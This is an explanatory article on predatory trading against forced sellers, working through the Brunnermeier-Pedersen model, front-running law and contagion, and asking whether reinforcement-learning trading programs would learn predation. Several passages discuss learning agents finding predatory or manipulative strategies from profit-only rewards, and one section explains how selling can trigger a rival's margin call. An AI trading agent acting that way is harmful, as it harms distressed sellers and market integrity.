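# Predatory trading against distressed institutions and whether learning agents would adopt it

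## Forced sales, price impact and trading programs that learn

Predatory trading is trading that exploits or causes another trader's need to reduce its positions. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) gives this definition, and its model is still the usual starting point. The typical victim is a large fund or bank that has to sell quickly. Traders who know or guess this sell the same asset, wait while the victim's selling pushes the price down, and buy it back at the lower price. Much of this is lawful. The best-known alleged case involves Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and the wealthy) that nearly collapsed in 1998. Business Week later alleged that firms trading with it had sold the assets it needed to sell.

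Economists first studied predatory trading in human traders. Some firms now train trading programs by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. A newer question is whether such a program would learn predatory trading without being told to.

### From a price fall to a forced sale

An invented fund called Alder has $20 million from investors and an $80 million bank loan. It spends the $100 million on one million shares of a company at $100 each. Its leverage (total assets divided by the investors' money) is five, so a 1% fall in the share price costs the investors 5% of their money.

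The shares secure the bank's loan. Every day the bank marks them to market, valuing them at the current market price. Under the loan's margin requirement, Alder's equity, the value of the shares minus the debt, must be at least 15% of the value of the shares. At $100 a share it is 20%. If the price falls to $92, the shares are worth $92 million, the debt is still $80 million, and the remaining $12 million of equity is only 13%. The bank then issues a margin call, a demand that Alder restore the 15% at once.

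Alder could do this with $1.8 million in cash. If it has no spare cash, it must sell shares. Its equity of $12 million supports a holding of $80 million (12 divided by 0.15), so it has to sell $12 million worth, or about 130,000 shares. This is a forced sale, meaning that the seller cannot postpone it in the hope of a better price, and Alder is now a distressed trader.

The calculation assumes Alder can sell all those shares at $92. Suppose every 100,000 shares sold lowers the price by $1. Alder's selling then reduces the value of the shares it still holds, so its equity shrinks again and it must sell more. Alder stops only after selling about 286,000 shares, more than twice the first figure, with the price near $89.

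Pedersen (2009), in *When Everyone Runs for the Exit*, calls this loop a loss spiral and describes a second one. Falling and volatile prices make lenders nervous, so they raise the margin requirement just when borrowers can least afford it. If Alder's bank raised its requirement from 15% to 20% with the price at $92, Alder would have to sell $32 million of shares instead of $12 million, even before counting the effect of those sales on the price. A fund may also have to sell because its investors withdraw their money or because its own risk limits require it to cut positions when markets become turbulent.

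### What a large sale does to the price

Price impact is the change in price that a trade causes. An exchange keeps an order book, which lists the prices at which people offer to buy or sell and the number of shares at each price. RBC Borealis' *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution* gives the example of a buyer who wants 1,750 shares and will pay at most 166.01. Sellers offer 500 shares at 166.00 and 250 at 166.01. The buyer takes all 750, which raises the price because the cheapest remaining offer is now higher. A large sale lowers the price in the same way, by using up the highest bids. Market depth is the quantity on the book near the current price, and the less there is, the further a given sale moves the price. Because new orders keep arriving, institutions usually split a large sale into many small ones and spread them over time, but a margin call may prevent this.

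Part of the impact may be permanent, typically because other traders infer that the seller has bad news about the company. The rest fades once the selling stops. Economists often assume that impact is permanent and proportional to the size of the trade, following a 1985 model by Albert Kyle. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) points out that measurements contradict both assumptions. The average impact of a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) reports this pattern for the Tokyo stock exchange. Early studies found that about two-thirds of the peak impact lasts. According to *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025), measurements over several days show it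 decaying further, perhaps to a small permanent remainder, but ordinary price movements soon make the remaining impact hard to detect. If everyone knew that Alder was selling only to meet a margin call, its sale would carry no news about the company, and most of the fall would probably reverse.

The rule of $1 per 100,000 shares is therefore a simplification, but it is good enough to show what is at stake. Suppose the bank withdraws its loan and Alder must sell all one million shares, which are worth $92 million at the starting price of $92. If nobody else knows Alder is selling, the price falls from $92 to $82, Alder receives an average of $87 per share, and it has $7 million left after repaying the bank.

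Now suppose a solvent firm, Birch, learns of the sale beforehand. Birch owns none of the shares, so it sells short. It borrows 500,000 shares for a fee, sells them, and must later buy the same number to return. Its selling lowers the price from $92 to $87. Alder's sale then lowers it to $77, and Alder ends up with $2 million instead of $7 million. Birch buys its shares back as the price recovers from $77 to $82. It sold at an average of $89.50 and bought at an average of $79.50, so it made $5 million before the fee, the same amount Alder lost because of Birch's trading. In the economic models, Birch is the predator, a term that doesn't imply anything illegal. The last $5 of the fall, which reverses when the selling ends and Birch buys back, is called overshooting.

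The arithmetic leaves out buyers who see the share at $77, expect it to return to $82, and buy early. Much of the disagreement among economists is about whether such buyers appear and have enough money.

### How others learn that a sale is coming

Birch's profit depends on knowing about Alder. The lender is the obvious source, since the bank that issues a margin call knows about it first and may have its own trading desk. Brokers see orders before they reach the market. Former staff can also be a source. Brunnermeier and Pedersen recount that when UBS Warburg proposed to take on the traders of the failed energy company Enron without their positions, opponents objected that those traders would know what Enron had to sell.

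Other sales are predictable from public rules. A fund that tracks a share index has to sell its shares in a company that leaves the index, and the index provider announces the change in advance. Laws or their own charters require many institutions to sell the bonds of companies that restructure their debts. Some investors place stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, and others can often guess those levels. In the stock market crash of 1987, many institutions followed portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling more as prices fell. The Brady Report, produced by the official inquiry, found that other investors had sold in anticipation of those sales.

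A large sale also shows up in prices. In August 2007, a group of funds that traded by computer model had to unwind similar portfolios within a few days. Pedersen followed a typical such portfolio minute by minute and found that on Tuesday, August 7, it lost money in 90% of ten-minute intervals. On Friday, as the selling pressure eased, it gained in 75% of them. If prices had moved at random, it would have gained in roughly half of the intervals. A trader who noticed the pattern could have profited without knowing which fund was selling, or why.

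### Front-running, anticipation and manipulation

People use "front-running" loosely for conduct that the law treats in different ways. Suppose first that Birch is Alder's broker and sells for its own account before carrying out Alder's order. This is front-running in the strict sense, the misuse of a client's confidential order. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, prohibits this for block trades (single, very large trades) in its rule *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions*. A firm with material non-public information about an imminent block trade may not trade on its own account until the information is public or out of date. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-52* adds that front-running smaller customer orders may breach other rules.

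A broker can harm clients just by passing on information about coming trades. *FINRA Suspends Broker for Sharing Block Trade Information* reports that one broker told some customers about coming block trades, and those customers placed 111 orders ahead of the trades. In 35 instances, institutional clients got worse prices, which cost them about $71,000 in total. FINRA suspended the broker for 18 months.

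If Birch instead works out from index announcements and exchange data that Alder must sell, it betrays no client and uses no confidential information. Trading on that inference is often lawful, but Alder still loses the same $5 million.

Market manipulation is also different, because it creates a false signal or an artificial price. For example, Birch might enter large sell orders that it intends to cancel, to make others believe that heavy selling is coming. Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish the two by the source of the profit, since a predator profits from the price impact of the victim's trades and not from that of its own. If Alder had not sold, Birch would have pushed the price from $92 to $87 by selling and back to $92 by buying, and earned nothing. The distinction is harder to maintain if Birch sells in order to trigger Alder's margin call, and the legal tests matter a good deal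 in that case.

### Programs that learn to trade

Most automated trading follows rules that people wrote. For example, Birch's engineers could tell a program to sell whenever the price has fallen in nine of the last ten intervals. In reinforcement learning, they instead specify a state (what the program observes, such as recent prices, the order book and its own holdings), a set of actions (buy, sell or wait, and in what quantity) and a reward (a number the program receives after acting). The program then searches by trial and error for a policy, a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The best policy has the highest expected total of present and future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. A learning trader is a trading program whose strategy comes from this process.

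One common method keeps a running estimate, Q, of the total reward to expect from each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards what the program has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward, s′ the next state, max Q(s′, a′) the estimate for the best action there, and γ the weight on the future. In this example, α is 0.1, γ is 1, every estimate starts at zero, and the reward is profit at the moment the program realises it. The program happens to sell short in a steadily falling market, then buys back at a profit of $10 a share. The estimate for buying back rises from 0 to 1, while the estimate for selling short stays at 0 because that step earned nothing by itself. When the program next tries the same sequence, the estimate for selling short rises to 0.1. Over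 many repetitions, the opening trade gets credit for the profit, although nothing in the calculation represents Alder or distress.

For this to happen, the program must sometimes try actions that do not currently look best, which is called exploration. Exploration costs money in a real market, so firms do most of the training in a simulator.

The Royal Bank of Canada's Aiden is a working example, though it carries out clients' orders rather than betting on prices. Its state has several hundred features, including recent price changes and the number of shares still to trade. Its actions are degrees of aggressiveness, from trading immediately to doing nothing. Its reward compares the prices it obtains with the market's volume-weighted average price over the same period. RBC Borealis, the bank's research arm, describes training Aiden in a market simulated from historical data, where several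 copies can compete and learn from one another. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* says that in live use the system learns from its experience in the market and adjusts to changing conditions.

What a program can learn depends heavily on the simulator. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) explains that historical data cannot show how prices would have moved if someone had placed a different large order. Many simulators assume that the program's own trades do not affect the price. In such a simulator, a program could learn to recognise a forced sale and sell ahead of it, but not that its own selling might cause one.

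Trading programs that learn still seem to be uncommon in live markets. In 2022 the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, studied a sample of high-speed trading firms for *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* and found that none used reinforcement learning in their trading algorithms, though some expected to do so soon. Practitioners consulted for *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the industry standards body FMSB, described AI mostly as a component of larger systems under human supervision. Human traders interviewed for St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) expect to stay in work for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents, though they have an obvious interest in that being true.

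A learning trader is usually rewarded for profit or return, with no term for harm to others. Alder's $5 million loss affects Birch's reward only through Birch's gain. Designers can choose other rewards. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) lists some that include penalties for holding too many shares, which protect the trader's own firm, and some that include measures of market quality, which come closer to counting other people's interests. The choice matters, since *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) produces both trend-followers and manipulators by changing what agents are rewarded for. Firms also set limits outside the learning program, such as maximum order sizes and caps on positions. These restrict how much Birch can sell but don't prevent it from selling ahead of Alder.

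### What people disagree about

Economists disagree about whether solvent traders, on the whole, prey on a forced seller or help it. Birch sells at $92, but it also buys at $77, when few others may be buying.

It is also disputed whether learning traders would find predation unprompted. The strategy takes only a few steps, but evidence from related problems is mixed. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) used a learning program to search for profitable manipulation. A conventional statistical method beat it in calm markets, and every method failed in volatile ones.

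Lawyers and regulators have to decide whether existing law covers predatory trading, especially when nobody at the firm intended it. Even those who want to limit it disagree about whether limits would also drive away the buyers a distressed trader needs.

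## The case that solvent traders prey on a forced seller

The argument that solvent traders make a forced sale worse rests largely on Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model. They assume that some large traders must sell, and work out what the other large traders would do if each cared only about its own profit. In their main case, the others sell too and buy back later. The model is simple enough to check by hand, which makes it easier to see where the profit comes from and which assumptions it depends on.

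### The model

There is one risky asset with S shares. At a known date T, each share pays an uncertain amount with expected value µ. Two groups own the shares before then.

Long-term investors, such as pension funds and private individuals, will hold more shares only at a lower price. At price p they want

Y = (µ − p) / λ

shares in total, so if λ is 1 they want one more share for every point the price falls. They may want a discount because they dislike risk, because the asset is complicated, or because they suspect that the seller knows something. They look only at the current price and don't try to profit from where it will go next.

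Large traders, such as hedge funds and the trading desks of banks, hold the other X shares. The long-term investors must hold whatever the large traders do not, so Y = S − X and the price is

p = µ − λ(S − X).

Each share the large traders sell lowers the price by λ, and each share they buy raises it by λ. They are indifferent to risk, so any price below µ is a bargain to them, and each wants to end up holding as many shares as it can.

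Two limits stop them from buying everything at once. The first is a position limit. Each large trader's capital or risk rules prevent it from owning or shorting more than x̄ shares, and together the large traders can hold fewer than S shares. Without this limit they would buy until the price reached µ, and a forced sale would have no effect.

The second is a speed limit. The large traders together can trade at most A shares per unit of time, and a trader that exceeds its portion pays a penalty large enough to deter it from doing so. Brunnermeier and Pedersen compare this to an order book that refills at a limited rate, or to a dealer who has to telephone customers one by one. With I large traders, a distressed trader must sell at a speed of at least A/I until it has no shares left. All the large traders learn at the same moment who is in distress.

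### Why a trader watches what the others hold

As with Birch, a solvent trader earns nothing from its own price impact when it sells and buys back. But it can influence when it trades relative to everyone else.

The algebra is short. Let a(t) be the trader's speed of trading, positive when it buys and negative when it sells, and let X₋ᵢ(t) be the number of shares the other large traders hold. Substituting the price equation into the total cost of trading gives

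∫ a(t) p(t) dt = constant + λ ∫ a(t) X₋ᵢ(t) dt,

where the constant depends only on the trader's first and last positions. A solvent trader therefore minimises the second term. It should sell while the others hold a lot and buy while they hold little. During a forced sale, everyone knows that the distressed trader's holdings are about to fall to zero, so the best time to sell is now and the best time to buy is when the sale is over.

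### A worked example

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's first example has S = 40, µ = 140 and λ = 1. Two large traders each hold 8 shares and can hold at most 10. When both are selling, each can sell 10 shares per unit of time (A = 20). The price starts at 140 − (40 − 16) = 116, and then one of the traders becomes distressed.

The distressed trader and the predator both sell all their shares, which takes 0.8 units of time and lowers the price from 116 to 100. The distressed trader is now out of the market. The predator buys 10 shares over the next 0.5 units of time, and the price recovers to 110, so it had overshot by 10 points.

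The authors distinguish three values for the seller's position:

- The paper value uses the current price, so it is 8 × 116 = 928.
- The orderly liquidation value is what the seller would receive by selling secretly while the other trader did nothing. The price would fall from 116 to 108, an average of 112, and 8 × 112 = 896.
- The distressed liquidation value allows for the predator. The price falls from 116 to 100, an average of 108, and 8 × 108 = 864.

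Selling eight shares in this market always costs the seller the first 32. The predator causes the second loss of 32 and gains that amount. It sells its own eight shares for 864 and then buys ten for 1,050, an average of 105 each, so it spends a net 186. If it had waited until the price reached 108 and bought its two extra shares on the way to 110, it would have spent 218. It ends with ten shares either way and has saved 32. The long-term investors as a group pay a net 678 in both cases, so none of the predator's gain comes from them.

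Helping would have cost the solvent trader money. If it had bought its two extra shares while the distressed trader was selling its first two, the price would have stayed at 116 during those trades. The solvent trader would have paid 232, 14 more than it paid by waiting, and the distressed trader would have received 14 more.

How much should the predator sell? The paper's answer is all eight shares, and a general formula is easy to work out from its numbers. Suppose the predator sells n shares, where n is at most 8, at the same pace as the distressed trader and then stops. It receives an average of 116 − n for them. Once the distressed trader has finished, the price is 108 − n. The predator then buys n + 2 shares while the price climbs to 110, paying an average of 109 − n/2. Its net outlay is

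(n + 2)(109 − n/2) − n(116 − n) = 218 − 8n + n²/2.

Without predation the outlay is 218, so the gain from selling n shares is

8n − n²/2.

The gain rises up to n = 8, where it is 32. It rises at a rate of 8 − n, the number of shares the distressed trader still has to sell (multiplied by λ, here 1). The predator earns 7.5 on the first share and only 0.5 on the eighth. The 0.5 agrees with the paper, in which the predator sells its final share at an average of 101 and buys it back at 100.50. Selling more after the distressed trader has finished would earn nothing.

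The predator sells its last five shares below 110, even though it knows the price will eventually settle at 110. This is the right choice because the distressed trader's remaining sales will push the price even lower.

Under the formula, profit also rises with each additional share sold, so a learning trader might find the strategy by trying one share, then two, then three, without understanding why it works. In a real market, though, ordinary price movements could easily hide the small gains from the last few shares.

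### More than one predator

A lone predator can take its time buying back. If there are several, each wants to rebuild its position before the others' buying raises the price, so they switch from selling to buying before the distressed traders have finished selling.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's second example keeps the large traders' total holdings at 16 shares and their total capacity at 20, but divides these among 3, 9 or 27 traders, a third of whom are in distress. With three traders, each starts with about 5.3 shares and can hold up to about 6.7. All three begin by selling, and the price falls from 116 to 110. After selling 2 shares each, the two predators start buying, each at the same speed as the distressed trader is selling. When the distressed trader has finished selling, both predators are at capacity and the price is 113.3.

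The rule about other traders' holdings determines when the predators start buying back. At a price of 110, the two traders other than a given predator hold 6.7 shares between them. They will hold the same total at the end, when the forced seller has nothing and the other predator is full, so neither predator gains by waiting longer. But if both had started buying back as soon as the price reached 113.3, a predator who waited instead would have seen the price keep falling and could have bought more cheaply. Some overshooting therefore remains even when predators compete.

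With two or more predators, overshooting equals

λ · x̄ · I_d / (I − 1),

where I_d is the number of distressed traders. The table gives the result for the three cases. The column for the sellers' receipts is worked out from the paper's formula for the distressed liquidation value. If the distressed traders could sell the same 5.3 shares secretly, with nobody else trading, they would receive 604.4.

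| Large traders | Of whom distressed | Lowest price | Overshooting | Sellers' total receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 110.0 | 3.3 | 598.2 |
| 9 | 3 | 112.5 | 0.8 | 603.8 |
| 27 | 9 | 113.1 | 0.3 | 605.1 |

Proposition 3 in the paper generalizes the pattern. If total holdings, total capacity and the proportion of predators stay the same, overshooting shrinks and approaches zero as the number of predators grows.

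In the last row of the table, with 27 traders, the predators still sell first and the price still overshoots, but the sellers do slightly better than they would by selling in secret, which slightly weakens the case for predation. They do better because the predators also buy, and a secret sale has no such buyers. The predators' early selling makes the price drop sooner, so the sellers get the low price for more of their shares. Whether this outweighs the benefit of the predators' later buying depends on how much spare capacity the predators have. If the large traders start nearly full, sellers remain worse off than in an orderly sale even with infinitely many predators (Proposition 6). In this example, the large traders would have to start with at least 82% of capacity, and they start with 80%. With a single predator, the seller always gets less than in an orderly sale (Proposition 5).

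Overshooting is an imperfect measure of harm to the seller. A price that falls and then rebounds is consistent with predation, but the seller may have lost a lot of money or none.

### Colluding predators

Competition protects the seller only if the predators don't coordinate. If the two predators in the three-trader case acted together, neither would need to rush to buy back. They would keep selling until the distressed trader had finished and then buy back, as a lone predator does. With the paper's numbers, the price would fall to 100 instead of 110, and the seller would receive 576 instead of 598.2. The predators' combined gain, compared with an orderly sale, would be 28.4 instead of 6.2.

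Each trader would be tempted to cheat by buying early, while the price was low. Nothing in the model can stop this, because the traders do not see each other's trades and so can't punish a cheat. Brunnermeier and Pedersen say tacit collusion might arise if traders could see each other's trades, but they leave modeling that case to others.

Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan model large traders who meet repeatedly. These traders mostly refrain from exploiting one another when one is forced to sell, since each may need the same favour later, and the market looks liquid as a result. When the stakes are high, this cooperation can give way to predatory trading. Repeated dealing could therefore protect a distressed trader whom the others expect to meet again, or help predators coordinate against one who is about to leave the market. A fund in its final liquidation is closer to the trader who is leaving.

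### Predators who sell first

So far, the predators and the distressed trader have started selling at the same moment. But a distressed trader may delay, perhaps because it hopes for a recovery or doesn't know that others have found out about its distress. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's Proposition 8 covers this case: the predators sell first, wait, and buy back while the distressed trader sells.

In the three-trader example, each predator now sells 4 shares instead of 2, and the price falls to 108 before the distressed trader has sold anything. The price then rises while the distressed trader sells, because the two predators buy faster than it sells. It receives about 590, 14 less than in an orderly sale, compared with a shortfall of 6 when everyone started together. Overshooting also increases, from 3.3 to 5.3 points.

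A single predator benefits even more from a head start. In the two-trader example, it can sell all eight of its shares while the distressed trader still holds all eight. It then gains 8 points on each share, for a total of 64 instead of 32. If it also sells short up to its limit of 10 shares, it sells 18 in all and gains 144. Birch made its $5 million from Alder in this way.

Changes to a share index give some evidence of this pattern. Since 1989, Standard & Poor's has announced changes to its S&P 500 index about a week ahead. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite a study by Lynch and Mendenhall, who found that the price of a deleted share drops on the announcement, keeps falling until the deletion takes effect, and then partly recovers. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because many index funds seem to trade a day early, and competing predators should then have made the price recover a day early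 too. Brunnermeier and Pedersen suggest that a single large trader, collusion or ordinary selling pressure could explain the delay.

### Does everyone know about the sale?

The predators in the model are remarkably well informed. They know who must sell and when, and once the sale begins they know how the price will move.

*Strategic Execution in the Presence of an Uninformed Arbitrageur* (Moallemi, Park and Van Roy, 2008) limits what the rival knows about the seller. The seller must sell a large position by a deadline. A single rival knows the deadline and has a rough idea of how large the position might be, but sees only the price. Since the price also moves at random, the rival has to keep revising its estimate of the position. The seller knows this and chooses its trades partly to mislead the rival.

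The outcome depends on how large the seller's position is likely to be compared with ordinary trading. A small seller can ignore the rival, who can't tell its trades from noise, and spread the sale evenly. A very large seller would reveal itself by selling evenly, so it does better to wait and sell almost everything in the last two of the twenty periods, when the rival no longer has time to profit from what it learns. The rival earns close to nothing at either extreme and the most somewhere in between.

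This weakens the case for predation, but less than it seems to, because hiding is expensive. If selling the whole position at once costs 1, spreading the sale over twenty periods with no rival costs about 0.53, and selling it all in the last two costs 0.75. The large seller pays over 40% more because a predator might be there, even though the predator makes almost no money. A seller that spreads its trades evenly despite the rival can pay up to twice as much as one that plans for it. Unlike in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the seller loses more than the predator gains, and others in the market get the difference.

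A distressed trader may also be unable to hide its sales. A fund that has chosen to leave a position quietly can wait until the last moment, but a lender who has issued a margin call may want to see sales immediately, and the lender knows about the sale anyway.

### Is capital really scarce?

The result depends more on position limits than on any other assumption. If the solvent traders have enough unused capacity under those limits, they compete to buy the distressed trader's shares from the start, and the model predicts that they will help the distressed trader instead of preying on it.

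Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue that this spare capacity will usually be missing. Before any crisis, the asset trades below its expected value, so a trader who keeps capital idle gives up profit. A trader will do this only if it expects to make more from a crisis, which it couldn't if plenty of buyers appeared. Under their assumptions, if there are ten large traders, a 10% chance that one of them becomes distressed, and no disclosure of the distressed trader's position, each trader fills 99% of its capacity beforehand. Predation becomes profitable once traders have filled about 89%.

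The argument is sound within the model, where the number of large traders is fixed. It doesn't cover outsiders who hold cash for other reasons and buy when they see a bargain. How quickly they could do so is an empirical question, but they have less time when a margin call is due within hours than when a fund declines slowly.

Predation can also occur without position limits, provided that the other traders have no wish to own the asset. Campbell and Nutz (2025), in *Optimal Execution among N Traders with Transient Price Impact*, study a seller and any number of predators who start with no shares and must finish with none by the seller's deadline. The price impact of each trade fades at a steady rate. Predators always raise the seller's cost in this model. If the impact hardly fades during the sale, one predator raises the cost of price impact by about 50%, and a very large number roughly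 doubles it. If impact fades by 63% over the length of the sale, a very large number raises that cost by 50%.

More predators therefore hurt the seller in Campbell and Nutz's model but help the seller in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's. Brunnermeier and Pedersen divide a fixed amount of capital among more traders, who compete to buy because each wants to own the asset in the end. Campbell and Nutz add traders who plan to end with no position in the asset. For a real forced sale, it matters whether the firms that have noticed it want to own the asset or only to profit from the price swing.

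### Would long-term investors stand by?

The long-term investors in the model behave oddly. They buy at 116 when the price is about to fall to 100, and sell at 101 when it is about to reach 110. Brunnermeier and Pedersen justify this by saying that such investors lack the information, skill or time to predict short-term prices. That is plausible for a pension fund over a few hours, but less so over several weeks or when newspapers are reporting the seller's troubles.

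Better-informed investors would both help and hurt the seller. They would buy whenever the price fell below 110, but they would also refuse to pay more than 110. By the simplest calculation, if everybody in the first example knew that the price would settle at 110, it would go there at once and the seller would receive 880, which is more than the 864 it gets under predation but less than the 896 it gets from a secret sale.

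Risk-averse investors could make a fire sale worse. *Predatory Trading in a Rational Market* (Fardeau, 2022) replaces the passive investors with competitive, risk-averse hedgers, so price impact depends on their willingness to hold the asset instead of being fixed. Hedgers who expect a fire sale have a reason to sell before it, which adds to the pressure from the predators. That reason is strongest when the asset is very risky or the hedgers are very risk-averse. In calmer conditions, they may well be the buyers the seller needs. Brunnermeier and Pedersen suggest that a public announcement could help if it convinced long-term investors that the seller was in distress and had no bad news about the asset.

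### When traders respond to each other

In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, each trader chooses a trading schedule once it knows who is in distress, and keeps to it. Economists call this an open-loop equilibrium. In a closed-loop equilibrium, traders adjust to what has happened. *Optimal Execution in a Multiplayer Model of Transient Price Impact* (2016) explains that if one trader departs from the plan, traders still respond in the best way in a closed-loop equilibrium but typically don't in an open-loop one. The two kinds of equilibrium can lead to different trades.

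Brunnermeier and Pedersen sketch an argument that letting traders observe prices would change little in their model. If the supply of shares fluctuates at random, a trader who sees an unexpected price can't tell whether a rival has changed its plan, so it may as well continue with its own. The argument covers traders who observe prices but not those who can see each other's positions.

*Predatory Trading: a Game on Volatility and Liquidity* (Carmona and Yang, 2011) models one distressed trader and one predator who trade continuously. Each adjusts its trading speed at every moment according to the time left, the price and both traders' holdings. The distressed trader can only sell and has until the end of the day, while the predator starts with no shares and has about a week. Their trades move the price both temporarily and permanently, and other people's orders move it at random. The equations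 have no closed-form solution, so Carmona and Yang solve them numerically, working backwards from the deadline. They have good numerical evidence that the method converges but no proof that an equilibrium exists.

The most obvious change is that volatility, the size of random price movements, now matters. Those movements cancel out when traders follow fixed schedules and care only about average profit. Once they can respond to the price, both the distressed trader and the predator trade more intensely in a volatile market. In one simulated day, the distressed trader slows down while the price is low and catches up later, and this pattern is stronger when volatility is high. The predator's expected profit is also higher at high volatility for most combinations of price and holdings. Forced sales tend to happen in turbulent markets, so predation would be most attractive when sellers are most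 vulnerable.

Carmona and Yang also find that at high volatility the predator tends to hold more shares at the end of the day. They take this as a sign of more aggressive predation, but it could equally mean that the predator is buying more from the distressed trader. Their evidence that the predator earns more is therefore stronger than their evidence of how it does so.

The distressed trader is better off with the predator than without it when the permanent price impact is low, the temporary impact is high and volatility is moderate. Selling quickly is then expensive, but the price recovers soon afterwards. The predator has more time to sell, so it buys part of the position during the day and sells it gradually over the rest of the week. In effect, the distressed trader pays the predator for that extra time, and both gain even though neither is trying to help the other.

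The traders' ability to respond does not seem to cause this reversal. Carmona and Yang note that the reversal agrees with earlier work by Schöneborn and Schied, whose traders followed fixed schedules. Voß (2019), in *A two-player price impact game*, also uses fixed schedules and finds that a trader may exploit its rival or supply it with liquidity, depending on the ratio of temporary to permanent impact. *Closed-Loop Nash Competition for Liquidity* (2021) studies traders who follow the same signal, none of them a forced seller, and finds that letting them respond reduces excessive trading only modestly. The ability to respond seems to affect how hard a predator trades, but whether it preys at all depends more on how much of the price impact lasts and whether it has more time than the seller.

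## How predation can cause the distress it profits from

Birch can cause Alder's distress instead of waiting for it. Suppose Alder still has its million shares at $100, its $80 million debt and its 15% margin requirement. It breaches that requirement once the price falls to about $94.12. If every 100,000 shares sold lowers the price by $1, Birch can push the price there by selling about 588,000 shares short.

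Suppose Birch sells 800,000 shares, which takes the price to $92. The margin call then forces Alder to sell about 286,000 shares, as before, and the price drops to about $89.14. Birch then buys back its shares, which raises the price to $97.14. It sold at an average of $96 and bought at an average of $93.14, so it makes about $2.3 million before the borrowing fee.

All of that profit comes from Alder's selling. If Birch had stopped at $95, Alder would have kept its shares, and Birch would have lost the fee. A learning trader that tried small short sales against Alder would lose money on them, so this strategy is harder to find by trial and error than the one in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's two-trader example, where each extra share sold earned a little more.

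In a bear raid, a ring of traders picks a stock that many investors have bought with borrowed money, sells it short until those investors get margin calls, and profits as the investors are forced to sell. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite Eiteman, Dice and Eiteman, who write that such raids were not uncommon before 1933. A principal at Long-Term Capital Management said that selling more hurricane insurance doesn't make a hurricane more likely, but that in financial markets, people who know a firm has sold insurance against an event "can make it happen".

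### The survival hurdle

Brunnermeier and Pedersen extend their model to cover traders who are not yet in distress. Each trader owns the risky asset and some other assets, and must liquidate if its total wealth at market prices falls to a fixed threshold. Other traders' selling can push a trader below the threshold by reducing the value of its position.

The survival hurdle is the level that a trader's initial wealth must exceed for it to avoid failure. The hurdle depends on how many traders market participants expect to fail. If everyone expects three traders to fail, including this one, and its initial wealth is at or below the hurdle for three failures, it will fail whatever it does.

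The hurdle rises with the number of expected failures (Proposition 4 in the paper), because more failures mean more forced selling and fewer predators competing to buy back early.

If the paper's earlier totals of 16 shares held and capacity to hold 20 are divided among six traders, its formulas give a starting price of 116. The price stays there if one trader fails, and falls to 112 if two fail, 108 if three fail, 104 if four fail and 100 if five fail.

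### Six traders and one shock

Brunnermeier and Pedersen illustrate the result with six traders, A to F. Trader A has enough wealth to survive if market participants expect one failure, but not if they expect two. B can survive two expected failures but not three, and C can survive three but not four. D, E and F can survive any number.

At first nobody fails. If everyone in the market expected one failure, none would occur, because every trader is above the hurdle for one. If they expected two, only A would fail. If they expected three, only A and B would fail, and if they expected four, only A, B and C would. The only consistent expectation is that everyone survives, and all six traders buy more of the asset.

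Then D loses so much on its other assets that it has to liquidate. Four outcomes are now possible:

- D fails alone.
- D and A fail.
- D, A and B fail.
- D, A, B and C fail.

If everyone expects D to fail alone, the other five sell only briefly before buying back, and A survives. If everyone expects four failures, the predators sell for longer, the price falls further, and A, B and C fail as expected, even though their finances are the same in both cases.

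A second shock removes the milder outcomes. If E's wealth also falls below the hurdle for one failure, at least two traders must liquidate, which is more than A can survive. A's failure brings the total to three, so B fails, and then C. Five of the six traders fail regardless of what traders expect, and F is the only predator left.

The model doesn't determine which of the four outcomes would follow a single shock, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a wider crisis is. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also leave out outcomes in which a healthy trader decides not to prey because the lower price might put it in distress too. That caution seems plausible when the predators have borrowed heavily and own the same asset, and it would make a crisis less likely to spread.

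### Attack or panic

The worst outcome can happen in two ways. In an attack, the predators coordinate. E and F might be able to bring A down by selling together, even if neither could sell enough alone. In a panic, the vulnerable traders do the damage themselves. C sells because it expects A and B to sell, and its selling gives them a good reason to do so.

A panic and a predatory attack might produce the same price chart, but they would need different remedies. Panicking traders lose from the crisis, so they would agree to stop selling if they could trust one another, whereas predators profit from it and lack that reason to stop. Some traders may not know which group they belong to. Brunnermeier and Pedersen point out that when prices are noisy and nobody can see everyone's losses, a trader may start selling as a predator and end up as prey.

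### How distress spreads to other markets

Suppose a fund that owns oil contracts and corporate bonds loses heavily on oil and has to reduce both positions. Traders who know what it owns sell the bonds before the fund does, and bond prices fall although nothing has changed at the companies that issued them. Other funds with the same bonds then lose money and may have to sell as well.

Economists had already modelled how one trader's losses can spread from market to market in this way. Brunnermeier and Pedersen add that predators amplify the effect in every market where the weakened trader has a position. In their account, contagion can spread between assets that have no economic connection because the same trader holds both. Researchers can test this if they can find out who owned which assets before the crisis.

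Predation can also make a hedge fail when its owner most needs it. A fund might buy one security and short another with identical future payments, expecting the two prices to move together. If the fund gets into trouble, predators trade against both halves of the position and the prices move apart. Brunnermeier and Pedersen report that JP Morgan Chase and Deutsche Bank began running "dealer exit stress tests", which estimate what a bank would lose if a rival had to leave the market.

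### Attacking a bank through its shares

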